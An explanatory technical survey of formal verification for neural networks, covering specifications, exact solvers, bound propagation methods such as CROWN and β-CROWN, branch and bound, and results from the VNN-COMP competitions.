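# Formal verification and provable guarantees for neural networks

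## What does it mean to guarantee a neural network's behaviour?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it for programs and hardware. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses the traditional task as M ⊨ P, read "M satisfies P". M might be a program whose parts lock shared data while they use it, and P the requirement that the parts never all end up waiting for one another. A proof that M satisfies P holds for every run of the program, including runs nobody has tried.

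In the past decade researchers have applied this method to neural networks. A guarantee about a network is a proof that its behaviour stays within stated limits, either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability. The motive is mostly safety, because networks now help to control vehicles and read medical scans. Some researchers also hope to obtain guarantees for far more general AI systems.

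### A network is a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, and returns another list, f(x). It computes f(x) in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds some constants (the biases) and passes every result through a simple fixed function, the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples.

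A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences. Each layer updates the numbers at every position by mixing in numbers from other positions, in proportions the network computes from the sequence. A language model, today usually a transformer, takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two tiny networks side by side. Both take two numbers, pass them through three neurons and return one number. One of them computes

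ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The other network has the same shape and the untidy weights that training tends to produce:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Judging by these outputs, it also computes the larger input, with a small error.

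### Tests and proofs

The evidence is misleading. For (−5, −5), every ReLU gives 0 and the output is 0.07, more than 5 away from the right answer. A ReLU never gives a negative number, and the three weights that multiply the ReLU outputs are positive. These two facts are enough to prove that the output can't fall below 0.07 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the network is wrong whenever the right answer is lower than that.

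Suppose now that both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and that the claim is only that the output stays within 1 of the larger input. The ReLUs switch on and off along two straight lines, which cut this square of inputs into three pieces. Within each piece the error changes linearly, so its extremes lie at the corners. The largest error at the five corners is 0.853, at (10, 0). The claim therefore holds for every pair in the square, which no amount of sampling could have established. The same point is a counterexample to the stricter claim that the error stays within 0.5. Realistic networks divide their inputs into an enormous number of pieces, so their verifiers need cleverer ways to handle them.

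A test covers one input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Tests can support claims about how often a system fails, but weaker ones than people often suppose. The paper infers that a car that drives a million miles without human intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. At 95% confidence, the clean record shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles. Even that assumes that road conditions stay the same, and the paper notes that human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

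### Stating the problem

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the verification problem as the question whether

∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)),

that is, whether the property ψ holds of the output f(x) for every input x in the set X. X and ψ together form the specification. In the example above, X is the square and ψ is the demand that the output lie within 1 of the larger input. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement or to find a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output breaks ψ. The pair (10, 0) is a counterexample to the stricter claim.

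The field's best-known benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a very large table of advisories into 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance and speed of an intruding aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One specification covers situations in which the intruder is far away and much slower, and requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest score, which would make it the worst option. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks violate this specification. For one of them, the paper derives a lower bound of 2.35% on the share of inputs covered by the specification that are counterexamples. An ordinary verifier would return a single counterexample,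 and its result would be the same whether the network failed on a tiny fraction of those inputs or on half of them.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false. A program that tries a million inputs and reports "proved" because none failed is unsound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds, as the check of the five corners does for the small network.

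Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they track ranges instead of exact values. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a layer takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each output lies between −2 and 2, so a verifier that tracks only these ranges bounds y₁ + y₂ between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels in the sum, leaving 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" for the property that the sum stays below 3, even though the property holds.

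For an image classifier it is hard to say what ψ should be. Bollig points out that anyone who could define formally which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Researchers have mostly settled for local robustness, the property that the decision stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes it as

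∀x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ArgMax(f(x′)) = ArgMax(f(x)),

where ArgMax picks the class with the highest score and ε is the permitted distance. If a network labels a photograph "car", for example, then every image that differs from it by at most ε must also get the label "car".

The property is modest because it covers only the surroundings of chosen images, and a network can satisfy it with a wrong label. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on such a narrow class of properties. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain this focus in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. Properties that do not depend on a particular sample would give stronger guarantees, but they are difficult to formulate for images and language, where a single input feature, such as a pixel, has no clear meaning of its own.

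When proving a property for every input is infeasible, a probabilistic guarantee may still be possible. It bounds how often the property fails, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks to fly a simulated drone and accepted only those for which they could state, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of simulated flights would break a safety limit or miss a performance target. The confidence level accounts for the risk that a bad controller performed well on the sampled flights by chance.

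To show with 99% confidence that a controller fails in at most 1% of flights, it is enough to run 459 random simulated flights without a failure. A controller that failed more often would have less than a 1% chance of completing them all. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million at the same confidence takes about 4.6 million flights without a failure. The guarantee holds only for the distribution of starting positions and disturbances from which the simulator draws.

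### What a proof leaves open

A proof connects a specification to a mathematical function, but people care about an aircraft, a diagnosis or a conversation. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, describes a chain from the properties people want, through specification and implementation, to reality, with a substantial difficulty at every link. Three gaps matter most for neural networks.

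A specification can fail to capture what people want. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires its output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The same problem occurs in image classification. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, it was certified to keep its correct answer if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then edited images by hand, within that limit, so that people would see a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 12% of the edited images.

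The proof was correct, but the permitted changes were large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, and the certificate guaranteed that the network would still answer 3. A tighter limit helps, since at 0.3 the hand-made edits changed how people read the digit in only 26% of cases. But Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance measure that perfectly matched human judgement would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

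Any guarantee about events, as opposed to outputs, needs a world model, a formal description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and the world can differ from that model. *Trustworthy AI* makes this dependence explicit by adding the environment to the formula: E, M ⊨ P. Cao and colleagues encountered such a difference when they moved their controllers from the simulator to a real drone. Two kinds of controller had passed the same statistical verification, but one completed its course and the other crashed. The one that crashed added a network's corrections to a conventional controller derived from an approximate model of the drone. Cao and colleagues blame the mismatch between that model and the real drone, although the same controller had outperformed the other in a more faithful simulator from the drone's manufacturer.

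Errors in a world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Proving a property of a network's outputs does not always guarantee the outcome that matters. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) note that a network may correctly command a turn whenever an intruder is dead ahead, but the aircraft may still collide because the result depends on how both aircraft move over time. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

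A deployed network can behave differently from its mathematical description. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of operations matters. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Most verifiers analyse the network as if it computed with exact numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that look harmless in exact arithmetic but misbehave under a particular precision or order of operations, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the problem.

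How much rounding errors matter depends on whether someone has tampered with the network. Murray searched three normally trained image classifiers for test images whose certificates rounding errors could invalidate at the usual distances, and found none. Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to increase its rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a certifier whose code is formally verified still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

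The file that stores a network is another source of ambiguity. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that ONNX, the standard format in which verifiers receive networks, has no formal definition of what a file computes. A guarantee about software also may not cover the hardware that runs it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the landing software. Their guarantee did not cover a defective transistor in the onboard computer or the physics of landing on Mars.

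### Routes to a guarantee

Researchers pursue guarantees along six routes, which differ in how much of the system they change. The most direct is to try to prove properties of an ordinary trained network as it is. Developers can also change the training to make the network easier to certify. Other researchers study the algorithm that the weights carry out, hoping that understanding it will shorten the proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does the reverse, using verifiers to certify claims about which parts of a network are responsible for its behaviour.

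More drastic options restrict the model's structure before training so that people can read how it decides, or replace the network with a program or a probabilistic model. The remaining option leaves the network opaque and proves something about the system around it. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes a simple case, in which an added component gives forbidden outputs zero probability, so a language model can only produce text that fits a given grammar. In the most ambitious version, Dalrymple and colleagues want to check a general AI system against a world model and a safety specification, even if nobody can interpret the system.

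## How does a verifier prove a property of a trained network?

A very small network is enough to show each method at work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. It has two ReLUs, which receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and its output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The task is to prove that y ≤ 2.5 for every input in this square. The largest output is in fact 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1, so the property holds with some room to spare.

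Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns 0). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits, so verifiers need ways to avoid checking each one. Some search for a counterexample with a solver that treats every ReLU exactly. Others compute an upper bound on y, which may be too high, and refine it only where it fails to prove the property.

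### Exact encodings

Such a network is linear except for its ReLUs, and computers can solve linear constraints well. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exist. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended it to ReLUs.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h. It looks for values that satisfy the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the desired property, which here is h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. At first it ignores the requirement that h equal ReLU(z). Once it finds values that fit the linear constraints, it picks a pair that violates this requirement, changes one of the two values to fit the other, and repairs any linear constraint the change breaks. If it has had to repair the same pair five times, it splits the problem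 into one search with the ReLU on and another with it off. Values that satisfy all the constraints, including the ReLU requirement, are a counterexample. If every search ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

During the search, Reluplex also derives tighter limits on the variables, which can show whether a ReLU is on or off without a split. In the worked example, these limits are enough to prove the property. Because z₂ is at most 2, so is h₂, and a counterexample would need h₁ to be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so h₁ = z₁. By the same argument, h₂ = z₂. Then h₁ + h₂ = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so no counterexample exists.

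Larger networks require splits. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. One property was that the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, in about 110 hours of computation and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. The number of splits was far below 2³⁰⁰ because splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

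Reluplex computes with rounded numbers for speed. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Its successor, Marabou, addresses the problem with certificates, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). When linear constraints contradict one another, you can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. In the worked example, adding h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂ gives h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which can't reach 2.5. Marabou can record these multipliers for every case it has closed, and a separate program then redoes the additions, so users need to trust only this much simpler checker and not the search. In the 2024 version, certificates work with some of Marabou's features but not, for instance, with parallel solving.

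Marabou also searches differently. By default, it adds up how much each ReLU pair violates its requirement and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it has to split, it chooses the ReLU that affects this total most.

Another exact method hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

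h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. With a = 0, the first and third force h = 0.

An optimiser typically starts by letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1. In the worked example, where l = −2 and u = 2, it can choose x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and set both switches to 0.75. The constraints then allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, so y appears to reach 3, although the network's actual output at that point is 2. The optimiser next fixes the switches at 0 or 1, one at a time, until it proves that the true maximum is 2.

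Tight values of l and u make this far easier. If l is not negative or u is not positive, the ReLU has only one possible state and needs no switch. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute rough limits first and tighten them only for ReLUs that could still be on or off. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and for at least half of the images the optimiser had no cases to explore. When they computed the limits for all possible images, instead of only those close to the image being checked, the average rose to 58 seconds. With tight limits they could handle networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, they proved that 4.38% of the test images had a counterexample and the rest had none.

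### Bound propagation

Exact solvers spend most of their effort distinguishing states that may not matter for the property. Bound propagation gives up exactness and computes bounds for each layer from those of the previous layer. If the final bound is tight enough, the property is proved.

The simplest version tracks an interval for every value. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. In the worked example, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2. This gives the bound y ≤ 4, which is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5.

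As in the earlier example of an incomplete verifier, intervals do not record that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs. Every further layer loses information in the same way, and the losses multiply. Suppose a chain of layers without ReLUs takes two inputs between −1 and 1, and each layer replaces two numbers by their sum and their difference. Two such layers in a row double the original numbers, so after ten layers the values lie between −32 and 32. But the interval limits double at every layer, reaching −1,024 and 1,024.

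Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how much intervals loosen a network's bounds, using digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. To save memory, they split the networks across two processors and replaced more precise bounds with intervals within each split zone. With one zone, and no ReLU inside it, the final bounds did not change beyond rounding. With two zones they changed by about 4 to 6, and with three by more than 700. The bounds remained sound, but bounds that loose prove very little. Intervals are still attractive because they take little more computation than running the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that training can make a network's interval bounds tight.

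To keep track of shared inputs, a verifier can bound each ReLU by straight lines instead of constants. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. With l = −2 and u = 2 it becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1, and therefore

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

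This time x₂ cancels, and the bound improves from 4 to 3. It still misses the target by 0.5.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into an algorithm for deep networks, called CROWN. It works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. To obtain an upper bound, replace each ReLU by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
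3. Express the ReLUs' inputs in terms of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function of the inputs, so its maximum over a box is easy to compute. It equals the value at the centre plus, for each input, the absolute value of its coefficient times half the box's width in that direction. For x₁ + 2, this is 2 + 1 = 3.

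The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first bound the input of every ReLU in the earlier layers by the same procedure. This takes more computation than interval bounds, but in 2018 CROWN could still certify an input for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. It also handles smooth activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, with suitable pairs of lines.

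CROWN chooses the slope α of each lower line by a fixed rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjust the slopes step by step to make the final bound as tight as possible, much as training adjusts weights. This method is known as α-CROWN. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the optimisation can stop at any moment without endangering soundness. To see the effect, take a lower bound on y in the worked example:

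y ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂.

If both slopes are 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. If both are 0, the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact.

The upper bound stays at 3 because both ReLUs have positive weights, so only their upper lines affect it. Optimising these constraints better would not lower it. The mixed-integer solver also got 3 when its switches could take fractional values, and in general fractional switches permit exactly the region between the ReLU and its upper line. The weakness is that these constraints bound each ReLU separately, without accounting for the other.

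Other tools propagate geometric shapes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. Because several neurons can share the same unknowns, a zonotope preserves the relation z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. Each ReLU that could be on or off adds a new unknown to cover the error. For the worked example, a standard zonotope again gives 3. A star set also allows linear constraints on the unknowns, so it can describe the network's outputs exactly if the tool splits it at every undecided ReLU, but computing many of the bounds requires solving a linear program. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV can also construct the complete set of counterexamples for a network.

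### Branch and bound

When a bound is too weak, a verifier can divide the problem and try again on the parts. In the worked example, suppose it first splits on z₁.

If z₁ is negative, the first ReLU returns 0 and y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2, which proves this case. If z₁ is zero or more, then y = z₁ + ReLU(z₂), and the linear bound on the remaining ReLU gives

y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

That fails, so the verifier splits again on z₂. If z₂ is also zero or more, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If z₂ is negative, y = z₁ ≤ 2. In all three final cases, y stays below 2.5. Together these cases cover the whole square, so the verifier has proved the property.

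A verifier can use branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as growing a tree, with the original problem at the root and two new branches wherever a bound fails. The verifier can stop once it has proved every branch or found a counterexample. It needs to fix only enough ReLUs on each branch to settle it, but in the worst case each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases.

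A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5 gives three strips, on which the linear relaxation bounds y by 1.34, 1.8 and 2.4. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel changes very little, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split on ReLUs.

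Which ReLU the verifier splits matters a great deal. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the ReLU with the largest estimate. A more careful rule, filtered smart branching, tests the best few candidates with a fast bounding method before choosing one. Ren and colleagues save time by not computing a bound after every split. Because bounds nearly always improve further down a branch, their verifier fixes several ReLUs at once, checks the bound, and searches back for the first point at which it is good enough. This reduced average verification time by 17–30%.

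Until about 2020, most verifiers of this kind computed the bound for each case with a linear program. A linear program fully accounts for the conditions that define a case, such as z₁ < 0, but it is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. CROWN runs well on GPUs, but at the time it could use the conditions only by replacing the affected ReLU with a single line.

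Xu and colleagues pointed out that ignoring the conditions can even make branch and bound incomplete. The worked example shows this if we add a third ReLU with input z₃ = x₁ − 0.5. When z₁ and z₂ are both negative, x₁ must be negative, so z₃ can't be positive. A verifier that ignores the conditions may still create this impossible case, with z₃ positive, compute a bad bound for it, and have no ReLU left to split. Xu and colleagues used a linear program as a fallback to detect such cases.

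β-CROWN removed the need for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the conditions into the bound with a standard device from optimisation, Lagrange multipliers. Suppose that z₁ is negative and the quantity to bound is y + x₂. The linear relaxation gives

y + x₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,

which is at most 2 over the square. But z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is negative here, so −βz₁ is positive for any β > 0, and adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true. With β = ½ the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, which leaves a bound of 1. In general, for a network output f that should stay positive, the method computes

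min f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c,

where the minimum on the left covers only the inputs that belong to the case, while the one on the right covers the whole input box. The backward pass supplies a, P, q and c, and there is one multiplier β for each ReLU that the case has fixed. Every choice of β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. With the best α and β, the result is as tight as that of the linear program with the same l and u.

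The verifier can now detect impossible cases. In the example with three ReLUs, the conditions of the impossible case would make z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃ negative, but it always equals 1. Adding −β(z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃) to an upper bound therefore subtracts β from it. As β grows, the bound falls below any target, and the verifier can discard the case.

These steps are all matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a one-hour limit per property. A verifier that used linear programs on ordinary processors examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 39 minutes on average and left 36% of the properties unresolved. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases in under four minutes and left 6% unresolved. Using filtered smart branching instead halved β-CROWN's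 time.

They also tested a digit classifier on 200 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. No verifier could have certified more than 76.5% of the images, because the classifier either mislabeled the rest or an attack fooled it on them.

| Method | Images certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, without splitting | 1.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Semidefinite relaxation, which also constrains products of neuron values | 43.4% | over 20 hours |
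| PRIMA, which bounds several ReLUs jointly | 44.5% | 136 seconds |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 70.5% | 21 seconds |

Computing hundreds of thousands of quick, rough bounds proved more than computing a single tight one. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021.

### Cutting planes and clipping

More cases are not the only remedy for a weak bound. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that holds for the real network but rules out some of the impossible values that the relaxation permits. In the worked example,

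ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ x₁ + 1

is such a constraint. The two sides are equal at all four corners of the square, and the left side is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so the inequality holds everywhere in between. It gives y ≤ 2 without a single split. No bound on one ReLU alone could have achieved this, because the constraint links the two.

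Useful cuts are hard to find in a large network. α,β-CROWN can take them from a mixed-integer solver or derive them from combinations of ReLU states that branch and bound has already ruled out. Cuts also make each bound slower to compute. In experiments reported in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025), adding cuts from a mixed-integer solver to β-CROWN raised the share of properties proved on one image benchmark from 67% to 83%, but more than doubled the average time per proof.

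Clip-and-Verify itself attacks a different weakness. The lines around a ReLU are only as good as the limits l and u, yet most verifiers compute these limits once, at the start, and keep them for every case. Recomputing them in full can take ten seconds per case in a network with a few thousand neurons. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a bound that fails still contains information about where counterexamples could be. The failed bound in the worked example was y ≤ x₁ + 2. An input with y above 2.5 must therefore have x₁ above 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. On the remaining strip, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and

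y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

The property is proved, again without any split.

This is the faster of two variants. It shrinks the box of inputs and then updates all the limits from linear bounds the verifier has already stored, which takes about 0.3 seconds instead of ten. The other variant, "complete" clipping, uses each constraint directly to tighten the limits of individual neurons. With a single constraint, finding the exact answer takes little more than sorting a list of ratios. With several, the method improves one multiplier at a time, and it was over 880 times faster than a commercial linear-programming solver at similar accuracy.

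On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each case took longer. On another benchmark, it halved the number of cases but increased the time from 26 to 47 minutes, while the variant that needs less computation reduced the time to 20 minutes.

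## How large a network can be verified, and what stands in the way?

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Universities and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. In each problem, a verifier receives a network, a specification and a time limit, often only a minute or two, and must prove that the network meets the specification or produce a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal price and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

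### What the competitions found

In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 others that fewer than half of the teams had voted for. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the regular benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4). α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. NeuralSAT records failed combinations of ReLU states so that it can skip them later.

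That share is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). The 124 problems that α,β-CROWN left open all concern image classifiers. A selection of benchmarks shows how little its success depended on size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on the advisories across broad ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
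| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label under small changes to the image | 129 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Output stays on one side of a given number | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | A car in the generated image appears at about the requested distance | 21 of 21 |
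| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label when chosen pixel values change | 18 of 18 |

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July, with 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points and 3,164 of 3,373 problems solved. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came close behind with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 problems solved. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines most of the known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU.

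Verification tools have also improved. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems, up from 129 a year earlier, although the images are chosen at random and may differ between the two years. The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer separates the leading tools, because three of them solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems originally took days.

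One entrant, SuperSimple, served as a baseline. It attacks the network to find a counterexample and, if that fails, tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting into cases. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Most of the sophistication of modern verifiers therefore goes into finding proofs.

A new version of the competition's specification language can also express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. In 2026, all the regular benchmarks came in both the old and new versions.

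### Why the number of parameters misleads

α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 problems but only 62.5% of the vision transformer problems, even though VGG-16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters. One reason is the size of the input sets. Some VGG-16 properties allow a single pixel value to change, while others allow all 150,528 to change.

A neuron in the first layer shows why this matters. It computes

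z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If each input to a neuron can change by at most ε, its pre-activation z can change by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the state of its ReLU is uncertain only if z is closer to 0 than this amount. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, weights with an average size of 0.02, and an ε of 1/255, z can move by about 0.24 if all the inputs can change. If only one can change, z typically moves by about 0.00008, and the ReLU almost certainly keeps its state. In VGG-16, each early neuron also receives only a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel does not affect most of them.

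For this reason, a proof about VGG-16 can be much easier than the network's size suggests, but it also establishes much less. The 18 problems each concern a small neighbourhood of one image, and 17 ended in a proof and one in a counterexample. These results don't establish how the network classifies any other photograph.

At the opposite extreme, ACAS Xu's properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so many ReLUs can change state. But each network has only 300 ReLUs and five inputs, so input splitting works well. Input splitting also helps with the image generators, whose inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network then uses the generated picture to estimate the car's distance, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. The combined network can have 68 million parameters, but every picture is generated from a point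 in a small five-dimensional box.

The vision transformers are hard to verify for several reasons. All 3,072 inputs can change, so splitting up the input region is infeasible. Besides ReLUs, transformers multiply computed values together and use softmax, which turns scores into proportions. A verifier must bound all these operations, and each bound adds some error. The benchmark's networks were already simplified to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by another that is easier to analyse. The resulting classifiers label only about 60% of test images correctly.

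The share of problems solved also depends on how they were chosen. For the transformers, the proposers removed images that a simple bound could already certify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200 cases and left the other 75 open. A random sample of test images would give a different share.

A benchmark called Relusplitter isolates the effect of undecided neurons. It takes an existing problem and rewrites the network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more ReLUs whose state is uncertain. A simple way to do this starts from a neuron that is always on, and therefore just passes on z. For any number c,

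z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

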